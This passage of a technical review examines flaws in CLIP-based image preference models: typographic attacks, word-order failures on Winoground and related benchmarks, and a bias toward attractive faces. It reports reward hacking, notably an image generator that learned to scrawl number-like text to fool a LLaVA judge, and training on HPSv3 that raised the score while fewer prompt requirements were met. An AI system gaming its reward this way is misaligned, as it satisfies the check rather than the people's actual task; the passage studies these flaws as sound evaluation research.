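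A medical model provides clearer evidence that CLIP's response to writing can survive further training. WhyLesionCLIP, which diagnoses skin lesions, is based on OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. When Hufe and colleagues added misleading written labels to its test images, accuracy on one set of melanoma images fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the attention heads that respond to writing brought it back to 81.4%. Close-up photographs of skin probably contain few words that could mislead a diagnosis, so the result fits the argument about untouched features. PickScore may have kept CLIP's response to writing for the same reason, if prompt words rarely determined which of its training images was preferred. But Hufe and colleagues didn't test the original ViT-L/14 on the same images, so their results don't show whether the medical training weakened the effect.

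### LLaVA and the weakness of its image encoder

LLaVA is a family of vision-language models that pass the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several of them by asking whether an image showed the object or the thing named on the handwritten note. The LLaVA models in this comparison all use the same OpenAI encoder, and CLIP itself scores only 33.9% with that encoder on the handwritten notes. LLaVA scored about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9% with 34 billion.

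The larger model got much more out of the same encoder, so the encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify the object in most of these photographs. The wrong answers come partly from how the rest of the system uses that information. (Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.)

Like the original CLIP and unlike LLaVA, PickScore and HPSv2 have no language model after the image encoder, so any correction for written words has to happen inside their image and text encoders.

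Another experiment by Westerhoff and colleagues suggests that a model's sensitivity to written words can't be predicted simply from its encoder's. They trained a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters on a different CLIP encoder, which by itself scores 74.8% on the photographs with handwritten notes. The new model scored 45.5% on them, against 54.7% for the original, though it should have done much better if LLaVA simply inherited its encoder's weakness. Some of this shortfall reflects a generally weaker model, since accuracy on the clean photographs also fell, from 97.2% to 89.7%. But the notes still lowered the new model's accuracy by 44 points, slightly more than the 42 points for the original.

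This result carries over to PickScore only in part. LLaVA uses the individual patch vectors, whereas the CLIP score in SCAM depends on the class token. A defense or strength that applies to the class token may not extend to the patches. PickScore uses the same final vector that SCAM measures, so the benchmark is a better guide to PickScore's starting point. MPS is harder to judge because its added cross-attention layer also uses the patches.

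Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer vision-language model, and tested it on questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, compared with a 23-point gain for ViT-H/14 on RTA-100. The two experiments used different tests and disabled the heads in different ways, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, a preference model with a Qwen backbone, such as HPSv3, may need a different remedy, if it has the problem at all.

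An early case of a generator exploiting this weakness also involved LLaVA. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and used LLaVA to judge whether the images matched. The generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the number in the prompt instead of drawing that many animals. Training rewarded whatever raised the score, and rough lettering was apparently easier to produce than the correct number of animals.

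The episode shows that a generator can find this flaw in a reward by trial and error, even when the generator spells poorly. It doesn't show that PickScore has the same flaw, because LLaVA isn't a preference model.

### Training CLIP against the attack

The strongest evidence that this kind of training can reduce the effect comes from Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*. They trained CLIP with methods that developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. On eight image collections with misleading words added, their best method raised average accuracy from 31.3% to 51.7%. CLIP's accuracy on the same collections without the words was 58.7%, so the training closed about three quarters of the gap. It also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures in several of the collections.

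Each training example is a single picture with a misleading word on it and two captions. For a picture of a dog with "cat" printed across it, the preferred caption is "an image of a dog" and the other is "an image of a cat". A program made these examples from labeled pictures. The word "preference" in the title is misleading here, because nobody compared any images.

This makes a large difference to what the network can learn. Let $y$ be the picture, $x_+$ the true caption and $x_-$ the caption that matches the writing. With the text encoder held fixed, two of the three methods they tried depend on the quantity

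$$h=k\,\big(E_{\text{img}}(y)-E_{\text{img}}^{0}(y)\big)\cdot\big(E_{\text{txt}}(x_+)-E_{\text{txt}}(x_-)\big)$$

where $E_{\text{img}}^{0}$ is the image encoder before training and $k$ is CLIP's scaling factor. The first bracket is how far the picture's vector has moved, and the second is the direction from "cat" to "dog". Training pushes the vector of a dog labeled "cat" straight toward "dog" and away from "cat".

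A PickScore example compares two pictures under one prompt. The pictures can differ in color, style, faces and lettering, and any of these may have influenced the user's choice. Afzali and colleagues' examples compare two captions for the same picture, so the picture's looks can't explain why one caption is right, and the writing in it always matches the wrong caption.

Their training was also fairly short, at three passes through a set of pictures from 100 categories. The learning rate, at $2\times10^{-5}$, was nearly seven times PickScore's peak, so the updates were larger. Still, PickScore's main obstacle is probably the content of its examples rather than the amount of training.

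A second experiment bears on whether preference training might change the response to writing by accident. Here Afzali and colleagues left both encoders alone and trained a single matrix $W$, which multiplies the image vector and the text vector before the comparison. Any such matrix can be taken apart as

$$W=U\Sigma V^{T}$$

where $V$ picks out a set of directions and the numbers in $\Sigma$ state how much to stretch or shrink each one. Raising those numbers to a power $t$ strengthens or reverses what the matrix has learned. By varying $t$ from −4 to 4, they could move CLIP smoothly between naming the object and naming the written word, with little effect on overall accuracy.

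This suggests that CLIP's vectors encode writing and objects in at least partly separate directions. If the same is true of writing and visual appeal, PickScore should have kept most of its response to writing, but the experiment didn't test that.

### A test that would settle the question

Running SCAM on PickScore and HPSv2 is the simplest test and should require little new code, since both models have CLIP's design, but the results could be misleading. SCAM tests which of two labels a model scores higher for an image, and preference training does not fix the overall level of scores under each prompt. If those levels shift, a model's SCAM result could change even if its response to writing does not.

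A better test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the image. For the prompt "a knife", the original ViT-H/14, PickScore and HPSv2 would each score five images: a knife, the knife with the word "knife" beside it, a lamp, the lamp with the word "knife" beside it, and the lamp with an unrelated word such as "honey" beside it. The last image is necessary because people may like or dislike lettering in general.

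Three differences between these scores contain most of the answer:

- $g$ is the score of the knife minus the score of the lamp, both without words. It measures how much the right content is worth.
- $d$ is the score of the lamp with "honey" minus the score of the plain lamp. It measures the effect of having any lettering at all.
- $c$ is the score of the lamp with "knife" minus the score of the lamp with "honey". It measures the credit for writing the prompt's word.

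The lamp labeled "knife" scores higher than the real knife whenever $c+d$ is greater than $g$. Fine-tuning may also stretch or compress all of a model's scores, so the three numbers should be in units of the usual spread in scores between images for one prompt. The table uses invented numbers to show what different results would mean.

| Invented result | $g$ | $d$ | $c$ | Higher score | Meaning |
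|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, before training | 8 | −1 | 7 | knife | starting point |
| No change | 8 | −1 | 7 | knife | CLIP's bias survives intact |
| Less credit for the word | 8 | −1 | 2 | knife | preference training has reduced the bias |
| More credit for the word | 8 | −1 | 11 | labeled lamp | preference training has strengthened the bias |
| Lettering costs points | 8 | −8 | 7 | knife | an acquired dislike of lettering hides the inherited bias |
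| Content counts for less | 4 | −1 | 7 | labeled lamp | the bias is unchanged but now decides the result |

The row "Lettering costs points" shows why the fifth image matters. In that row, the labeled lamp scores slightly below the plain lamp, so without the fifth image the bias would seem to be gone. But if a generator put some lettering in every image, the one with the prompt's word would still score highest.

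PickScore may give less weight than CLIP to whether an image matches its prompt, since there are signs that its training favored appeal over agreement with the prompt. This could make PickScore easier to mislead with written words in an image, even if its response to the words themselves is unchanged.

The remaining image, the knife with "knife" written beside it, tests whether the word raises the score when the content is already right. If it does, a generator trained to maximize the score would be rewarded for adding captions that nobody requested. The test should also include prompts that ask for lettering, such as a bakery with "Bread" over the door, to check that a low $c$ doesn't just mean the model can't read.

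Much of the material for the test already exists. SCAM includes photographs of knives, cameras, pens and trees, as well as photographs of other objects beside notes with those four words on them. "Knife" appears on 24 notes. Adding the words digitally should be adequate. Among models with more than 90% accuracy on the clean photographs, the handwritten and digital versions led to the same outcome, right or wrong, about 85% of the time. When the outcomes differed, the digital version was usually more misleading. The test should also include generated images, because PickScore was trained on them and may treat photographs differently.

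The models are easy to run together. *ReNO* (2024), a method that improves the output of fast image generators, already does this with PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and an unmodified OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. ImageReward is built on BLIP, so it would need to be compared with that model.

If the written word does raise an image's PickScore, switching off heads could help show how. The 15 heads that Liu and colleagues' method selects in ViT-H/14 have direct counterparts in PickScore and HPSv2. If turning off those counterparts removes most of $c$, the preference model still uses CLIP's route from the letters to the final vector, which would be good evidence of inheritance. If $c$ stays high, preference training has probably strengthened some other route. For MPS, the check would have to cover the patches as well as the class token, since writing could affect the score through either.

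## Failures on word order, attributes and relations

Researchers have tested PickScore and HPSv2 directly for the compositional blind spot, but they don't seem to have done the same for written words. On the best-known test, PickScore does about as well as ordinary CLIP models and HPSv2 does clearly worse. Tests based on people's ratings of generated images rank the models differently, partly because a model can do well on them without being sensitive to how the words of a prompt combine.

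### What CLIP's encoders record

Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP scores the caption "an orange square and a blue triangle" nearly the same as "a blue square and an orange triangle". The image and text vectors may not encode which color belongs to which shape, or they may encode it in a form that has no effect on the cosine between them.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, found that in simple scenes CLIP's vectors do record which attributes belong to which object. They first tested CLIP on its usual task of matching images with captions. For computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP had to choose between the true caption and a copy with the colors or textures swapped. Its accuracy on three sets of scenes was 50%, 53% and 58%, and guessing would give 50%.

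They then examined each encoder alone. For each kind of object, they trained linear classifiers, which use weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, to name that object's color or texture. One classifier might name the cube's color from the image vector, and another from the caption vector. The test scenes combined objects and colors in ways that did not appear in training. Accuracy was 95% to 99% on image vectors and 99% to 100% on caption vectors. Guessing would give 12% or 25%.

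As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to list the colors in a scene without linking them to objects. Classifiers still reached 66% on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. Encoders apparently keep some information about which color belongs to which object even when their training doesn't require it, which makes the near-perfect text result a little less impressive.

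An image encoder and a text encoder can both record which object has which color, yet the cosine between their vectors can fail to distinguish the right caption from the wrong one. Suppose the first number in each vector represents the contents of a scene (a cube, a sphere, red and blue). The image encoder records the arrangement in the second number, so a red cube with a blue sphere is (1, 0.3, 0) and the same scene with the colors swapped is (1, −0.3, 0). The text encoder records it in the third number, so the two captions are (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3). Every image then has a cosine of 0.92 with every caption. If a matrix moves the third number of the text vectors into second place, the cosine becomes 1 for the right pairs and 0.83 for the wrong pairs.

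Koishigarina and colleagues did the same with real CLIP vectors. They left both encoders alone and trained a single matrix $A$, so that the score became

$$E_{\text{img}}(y)\cdot A\,E_{\text{txt}}(x)$$

The training set included, for each image, a caption with swapped attributes as a wrong answer. Accuracy on the original choice rose to between 94% and 97%. The cosine between the classifiers' weights for classifying color from image vectors and those for classifying it from text vectors also rose, from 0.09–0.20 before the matrix was applied to 0.65–0.78 afterwards.

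The result is less clear-cut for real photographs. One part of SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, pairs each correct caption with a wrong one that swaps some of its words. The matrix raised a small CLIP's accuracy on this part from 62% to 74%. Retraining both encoders in full on similar examples gave 75%, so misaligned vectors may be only part of the problem. The image encoder also loses information in crowded scenes, where classifier accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. The study covers which attribute belongs to which object, not negation or who is doing what to whom.

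For preference models, these findings mean that fine-tuning would mainly have to align the image and text vectors rather than teach the encoders about simple arrangements. A matrix with about 590,000 adjustable numbers was enough for that, and PickScore's training could adjust far more. But Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix with a swapped caption for every image, whereas preference datasets compare images under a single prompt. Preference training can therefore leave the weakness in place even if the change needed to fix it is small.

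### How Winoground works

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this weakness. Four experts put together 400 items, each with two captions and two photographs. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, so a model that ignored order completely would give them identical scores. One item pairs "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

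The model scores all four combinations of caption and image. Call the captions $C_0$ and $C_1$, their matching images $I_0$ and $I_1$, and the model's score $s$. An item counts toward the **text score** if the right caption wins for both images:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$$

It counts toward the **image score** if the right image wins for both captions:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0)$$

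The **group score** requires all four inequalities. A model that assigned scores at random would get 25% on the text score, 25% on the image score and 16.7% on the group score. The group figure is one in six because the two correct pairings must have the two highest scores, and they are one of six equally likely pairs that could.

Here are invented scores for the lightbulb item:

| Caption | Photo of plants around a bulb | Photo of a bulb around plants |
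|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 27 | 29 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 25 | 31 |

The correct caption scores higher than the wrong one for both the left photo (27 to 25) and the right photo (31 to 29), so the item passes on text. But the caption about plants surrounding a bulb scores higher with the right photo (29) than with the left photo, which it describes (27). The item therefore fails on images and on the group score.

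Of all the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, only one matched this item correctly, and its margin was 0.00013.

### PickScore and HPSv2 on Winoground

In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested the preference models on Winoground and on EqBen, a benchmark in the same format. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Winoground: text | Image | Group | EqBen: text | Image | Group |
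|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 35.7 | 39.3 | 23.6 |
| HPSv2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 17.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.3 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 48.6 | 43.6 | 35.0 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 37.9 | 36.4 | 26.4 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
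| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | – | – | – |

PickScore's text score on Winoground is 4 points below CLIP's. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.278\times0.722+0.238\times0.762}{400}}\approx0.031$$

or about 3 points. The deficit is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. HPSv2's deficit of 16 points is about 6 standard errors. (Both models scored the same items, so a paired comparison would probably be more sensitive, but it needs the results item by item.)

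The CLIP row is the wrong baseline, however, because Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, in a version for larger images, while PickScore and HPSv2 started from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. Nobody seems to have published a Winoground result for ViT-H/14. *Distilling Knowledge from Text-to-Image Generative Models Improves Visio-Linguistic Reasoning in CLIP* (2023) has the nearest results, 27% for a CLIP trained on two billion pairs and 24% for an OpenCLIP model. These are presumably text scores, since CLIP models do far worse on the other two measures. Thrush and colleagues got 30.8% for a small OpenAI model. Ordinary CLIP models therefore range from about 24% to 31%. PickScore is just at the bottom of that range, and HPSv2 is far below it.

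HPSv2 and PickScore share a backbone, ViT-H/14, but their text scores differ by 12 points, or 4.6 standard errors, so preference training must have changed at least one of the scores substantially. If ViT-H/14 itself scored as low as HPSv2, PickScore's training would have had to double that score. It is much more likely that ViT-H/14 scores about the same as other CLIP models and that HPSv2's training lowered the score.

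The evidence suggests that PickScore inherited this weakness from CLIP. CLIP's text score is barely above chance, so the test could hardly have detected a further loss of understanding in PickScore. But it does show that training on half a million human choices didn't noticeably fix the problem.

The EqBen results agree with this but are weaker evidence, because the test appears to have only 140 items, judging by the percentages. HPSv2 is 7 to 9 points below CLIP on all three scores, but each gap is only 1.3 to 1.6 standard errors. PickScore is within 5 points of CLIP on all three.

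Lin and colleagues conclude that the models trained on human feedback do no better than chance. They attribute this to the bag-of-words behavior of the pretrained networks and suggest that the training data may contain too few compositional prompts. Their conclusion fits PickScore and HPSv2 but not ImageReward, whose text score of 42.8% is well above the 25% expected by chance. ImageReward's BLIP backbone has access to the image while processing the caption, which is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Comparing ImageReward with the BLIP-2 row can't confirm this, because its developers started from the earlier BLIP, although Lin and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned BLIP-2.

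VQAScore, Lin and colleagues' own method, doesn't compare two vectors at all. It inserts the prompt into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no.", and passes the question and the image to a vision-language model. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(x,y)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid y,\ \text{question about }x)$$

Their best version, CLIP-FlanT5, connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 11 billion parameters. Its group score is nearly six times CLIP's. On items that involve attributes such as color, it scored 59.4% to CLIP's 13.0%, and on spatial relations 57.3% to 8.5%. (These figures leave out items that also need counting, comparison or logic.)

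CLIP can fail a Winoground item for reasons other than composition. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) sorted the items by what makes them difficult and found 38 in which the crucial detail is hard to make out. CLIP got none of these right on the image or group score. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) counts another 78 that need common sense or knowledge of the world. Still, composition seems to be CLIP's main difficulty. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only in the category of items that don't test composition, and it did much worse on items with no special complication.

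### Why scores fall below chance

HPSv2's text score is less than half of what random scoring would give, and even CLIP's image score is well below chance. A model that ignored word order completely would pass no items, since the two captions would tie for each image and the same image would win for both captions. CLIP and HPSv2 respond somewhat to word order, but a consistent bias toward one caption or one image can still push their scores below chance.

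To see how, it helps to split the four scores of an item into parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
s(C_0,I_0)&=m+p+a+q & s(C_0,I_1)&=m+p-a-q\\
s(C_1,I_0)&=m-p+a-q & s(C_1,I_1)&=m-p-a+q
\end{aligned}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the four. The number $p$ is the advantage of caption $C_0$ whichever image it goes with, and $a$ is the advantage of image $I_0$ whichever caption it goes with. Only $q$ measures credit for the right pairing. Putting these into the definitions gives two short rules:

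- The item passes on text if $q>|p|$.
- The item passes on images if $q>|a|$.

In the lightbulb example, $m=28$, $p=0$, $a=-2$ and $q=1$. Pairing a photo with the right caption raises the score, but by less than the advantage that the photo of a bulb around plants has under both captions, so the item fails on images.

A preference for attractive pictures can produce this failure, because a photograph that is much more appealing than the other gets the higher score with both captions. Appeal can't explain a low text score, though, because each comparison between captions uses the same image.

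CLIP's image score is below chance even without preference training, and its design explains why. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the vectors of the captions and $v_0$ and $v_1$ those of the images, all scaled to length 1. Apart from CLIP's fixed scaling factor,

$$\begin{aligned}
4p&=(t_0-t_1)\cdot(v_0+v_1)\\
4a&=(t_0+t_1)\cdot(v_0-v_1)\\
4q&=(t_0-t_1)\cdot(v_0-v_1)
\end{aligned}$$

Captions with the same words have similar vectors, so $t_0-t_1$ is small, which shrinks $p$ and $q$ but not $a$. Any difference in how well the two images fit the shared words then outweighs what an image gains by showing the right arrangement, and the same image tends to score higher for both captions. The text score is affected less because $p$ and $q$ shrink together.

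The reverse happens when the images are nearly alike, since a small $v_0-v_1$ shrinks $q$ and $a$ but not $p$. In some Winoground items, both photographs come from the same series, with the same people and background. On these, the CLIP model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a text score of 8.7%, versus 30.8% overall. They suspect that models can't tell such images apart well enough, so one caption or one image gets the higher score nearly every time.

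If preference training makes appeal count for more, $a$ should grow and the image score should fall. PickScore's image score is 12.5%, slightly above CLIP's 11.5%. HPSv2's is 7.8%, which is below CLIP's, but only by 1.8 standard errors. Winoground may be a poor test of the idea because its pictures are professional photographs from Getty Images, which probably differ less in appeal than generated images do.

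HPSv2's low text score must have another cause. Either $p$ grew, so HPSv2 tends to score one caption higher regardless of the image, or $q$ shrank, meaning that training weakened CLIP's already low sensitivity to arrangement. Growth in $p$ would be unsurprising, since comparing images under a single prompt never penalizes it.

The published scores can't separate these explanations, but a count could. It would record how often the two right pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. The right pairings have the higher total whenever $q$ is positive, regardless of $p$ and $a$, and guessing would give 50%. If ViT-H/14 and HPSv2 did equally well on this count, HPSv2 would have kept the direction of CLIP's response to arrangement, but with a preference for certain captions that outweighs it. All the models are public, so this would take little work.

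### Ratings of generated images

Winoground uses photographs, but preference models usually score generated images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on 2,400 generated images from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that includes people's ratings of how well each image matches its prompt. The prompts fall into eight categories, such as numeracy ("five birds on a branch") and non-spatial relations ("a man holding a guitar"). The table gives Spearman correlations between each model's scores and people's ratings. A value of 1 means both put the images in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

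| Category | CLIP | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.282 | 0.263 | 0.219 | 0.580 | 0.678 |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.270 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.405 |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.601 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
| 2D spatial | 0.369 | 0.299 | 0.410 | 0.394 | 0.533 |
| 3D spatial | 0.315 | 0.139 | 0.416 | 0.401 | 0.339 |
| Non-spatial | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.495 |
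| Numeracy | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.471 | 0.484 | 0.473 |
| Complex | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.270 | 0.424 | 0.638 |

PickScore agrees with people less than CLIP does in seven categories, while HPS agrees with them more than CLIP does in six. But on Winoground, PickScore scored close to CLIP and HPSv2 scored lower.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of models. Kasaei and colleagues cite the original HPS paper for their HPS scores, but they cite the same paper when they mention HPSv2, so it isn't certain which one they ran. If they ran the original, its backbone and training data differ from those of the HPSv2 that Lin and colleagues tested. Kasaei and colleagues also don't name the CLIP network in their description of the setup.

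Many of the differences are also small. If the images are spread evenly, each category has 300, and the standard error of a difference between two correlations is roughly 0.08, again assuming the results are independent. Only one of PickScore's seven deficits, in 3D spatial relations, is more than two standard errors. HPS's clearest gains are in numeracy and shape.

A more basic reason for the conflict is that a bag of words is often enough to do well on T2I-CompBench++. Suppose the prompt is "a green bench and a blue bowl" and the generator makes both objects green or leaves out the bowl. A model that only checks for the prompt's words can correctly give the image a low score, because nothing is blue or there is no bowl. It fails only if the image shows a blue bench and a green bowl. Winoground consists of cases like that, whereas the images in T2I-CompBench++ come from Stable Diffusion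 1.4 and 2 and methods of the same period, which often got the contents wrong. HPS could therefore have improved at recognizing and counting objects without learning anything about word order.

Most of HPS's agreement with people can't be explained by people giving better-looking images higher ratings for agreement with the prompt, though this might contribute a little. Kasaei and colleagues also tested an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, and its correlations with the ratings were between 0.04 and 0.20.

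GenAI-Bench gives yet another ordering. For this benchmark, Lin and colleagues had professional designers write 1,600 prompts, about half of which require counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning. Three annotators rated how well the images from six generators matched the prompts. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a follow-up paper on the full set, reports these correlations with the ratings (Pearson's measure, which uses the scores themselves instead of their order):

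| CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

PickScore is far ahead of CLIP here, perhaps partly because of the choice of generators. They range from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, and the newer ones tend to produce images that are more attractive and more faithful to the prompt. On the simpler prompts, people gave DALL-E 3 an average of 4.3 out of 5 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 an average of 3.1. A model that simply favored the more polished images would agree with many of these ratings. The generators in T2I-CompBench++ are much closer in quality, so favoring polish would help less there.

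But that doesn't explain why HPSv2, which should have gained from the same shortcut, did no better than CLIP. This may be because these correlations mix images from different prompts. If HPSv2 gives some prompts high scores whatever the image, its scores will correlate poorly with people's ratings across prompts, even if it ranks the images for each prompt well. The same fault would also explain its low text score on Winoground.

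Another experiment in *GenAI-Bench* avoids this problem by comparing images only within a prompt. The researchers generated three to nine images for each prompt with DALL-E 3 or Stable Diffusion XL and kept the one that the metric being tested scored highest. Choosing by VQAScore raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the five-point scale. This was two to three times the improvement from PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward, which implies a gain of around 0.1 points for those models. Choosing by CLIP's score left the ratings unchanged or lowered them.

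This is the best evidence that preference training helps with composition at all. The task closely resembles the models' training, and the raters judged how well images matched the prompt, not how beautiful they were. HPSv2 also does better here than expected from its correlation across prompts. But the gain is small, and it may come from avoiding images with missing or malformed objects. The experiment doesn't require a model to distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere.

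### Longer prompts and newer judges

PickScore and HPSv2 haven't changed since 2023, so the tests from 2024 still describe them. (HPSv2.1 might score differently.) But the prompts people write have changed. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 310 difficult prompts for *Arena-T2I Hard*, averaging about 430 words, from a public site where users compare image generators. CLIP's text encoder cuts off its input after 77 tokens, or several dozen words, so a CLIP-based score can't reflect most of such a prompt, whatever the model has learned about composition.

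Ban and colleagues judged images for these prompts by having a language model break each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions, which a vision-language model then answered. If the answer to "Is there a dog?" is no, the question about the color of its collar also counts as failed. On 1,810 questions that a person had also answered, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. These questions are generally easier than Winoground items, so the percentages aren't comparable with those of Lin and colleagues. They do show that a current vision-language model with a checklist can verify most of the details that a single preference score misses.

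Ban and colleagues also trained generators on different rewards and measured the share of questions answered "yes" on ordinary prompts from the same site. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone lowered that share by 1.1%. Training on the checklist alone raised it by 6.8%, and training on both together raised it by 10.5%. PickScore therefore seems to carry almost no information about whether an image meets a prompt's specific requirements, though training on it does little harm.

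They attribute this partly to the dual encoder's limited ability to represent composition and partly to the open-ended preferences in Pick-a-Pic. Their result for HPSv3 suggests that the preferences matter considerably. HPSv3 is built on a Qwen vision-language model, so it has no separate encoders to misalign. But when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPSv3 alone, the share of requirements met fell by about 14% while the HPSv3 score rose by 33%.

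Models smaller than large language models can also judge composition. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes one that processes the image and caption together, as BLIP does. On Winoground, the network beats the encoder-based methods in the paper's comparison on the text, image and group scores.

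## Biases about image appeal and where they come from

Preference training was meant to make CLIP respond to how appealing an image is, and it did. In the test where PickScore and its unmodified backbone each picked the best of 100 images, Kirstain and colleagues also rated the picks with an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt. The predictor rated PickScore's pick higher than the backbone's for 68.5% of the prompts. PickScore still took the prompt into account. When the backbone scored how well images matched the prompt, PickScore's picks beat the aesthetic predictor's picks 90.5% of the time.

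People's choices between images also depend on who is in the picture. A model trained on those choices can learn to give higher scores to certain faces and bodies, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether an attractive face raises an image's score. They started with 100 pictures from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". They made four versions of each picture for each attribute using a Diffusion Autoencoder, a network that can rebuild a photograph with one attribute strengthened or weakened. Seven scoring models rated the resulting 16,000 images, each paired with the caption "a photo of a face". The researchers then correlated the strength of each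 edit with the score.

| Model | Backbone | Strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | heavy makeup, −0.33 | between −0.27 and 0.27 |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | blond hair, 0.37 | between −0.31 and 0.31 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | narrow eyes, −0.39 | 0.30 |
| PickScore | CLIP | attractive, 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MPS | CLIP | attractive, 0.49 | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | attractive, 0.68 | 0.68 |
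| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | attractive, 0.52 | 0.52 |

The first two rows give ranges because the paper lists only each model's five strongest correlations, and "attractive" isn't among them for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor.

Adding lipstick raised PickScore's score (0.51) but lowered CLIP's (−0.31), so PickScore isn't just exaggerating a tendency that CLIP already had. CLIP also scored faces higher when the edit made them more masculine (0.28).

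The label "attractive" overlaps with others. PickScore also rose with "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55), and HPSv2.1 fell with "chubby" (−0.58). For MPS, "pointy nose" and "attractive" had the same value to two decimals. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit meant to change attractiveness may also change related attributes or image quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a bias toward conventional good looks than of an effect of attractiveness alone.

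The CLIP control also has a weakness, because it may not be the model that the preference models started from. Mannering and colleagues cite OpenAI's CLIP paper for the control, whereas PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 started from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. Still, ViT-H/14 would have to differ greatly from the CLIP they tested to be the source of the biases.

HPSv3 is the best clue to where the bias came from. It shows the bias even though it is built on Qwen2-VL instead of CLIP, while CLIP itself does not. This suggests that the bias came from training on people's choices between images, which HPSv3 has in common with PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1.

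This argument would be stronger if the study had included an unmodified Qwen2-VL, which might already favor attractive faces when asked to rate pictures. The bias could also come from the training images rather than the raters' tastes. If image generators draw conventionally attractive faces with fewer flaws, raters who care only about flaws will choose attractive faces most of the time, and the preference models will learn to favor them.

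Two further checks make it unlikely that flaws in the edited images fully explain the results. First, on unedited photographs, HPSv3's score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of portraits that people had rated for beauty. Mannering and colleagues focused on HPSv3 here because the other preference models had been trained only on generated images. Second, they fitted a regression that predicts HPSv3's score from all 40 attributes and gradually raised the penalty for using each one. "Attractive" stayed in the regression up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next attribute, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25.

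Captions that a language model wrote for each image usually weakened the correlation, and for ImageReward they eliminated it. For the other four preference models, the correlation persisted with every caption tried, including an empty one.

The effect is smaller on ordinary generated faces than on the edited ones. Mannering and colleagues generated 50,000 faces with five generators and scored each face with the prompt used to make it. A separate network estimated the faces' attractiveness. Depending on the generator, these estimates had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.25 with PickScore and 0.09 to 0.35 with HPSv3. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores. The network was 81% accurate on CelebA's yes-or-no attractiveness labels, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher.

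### The raters

To find out whether people themselves favor attractive faces, Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told the participants that all the images were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, the participants rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

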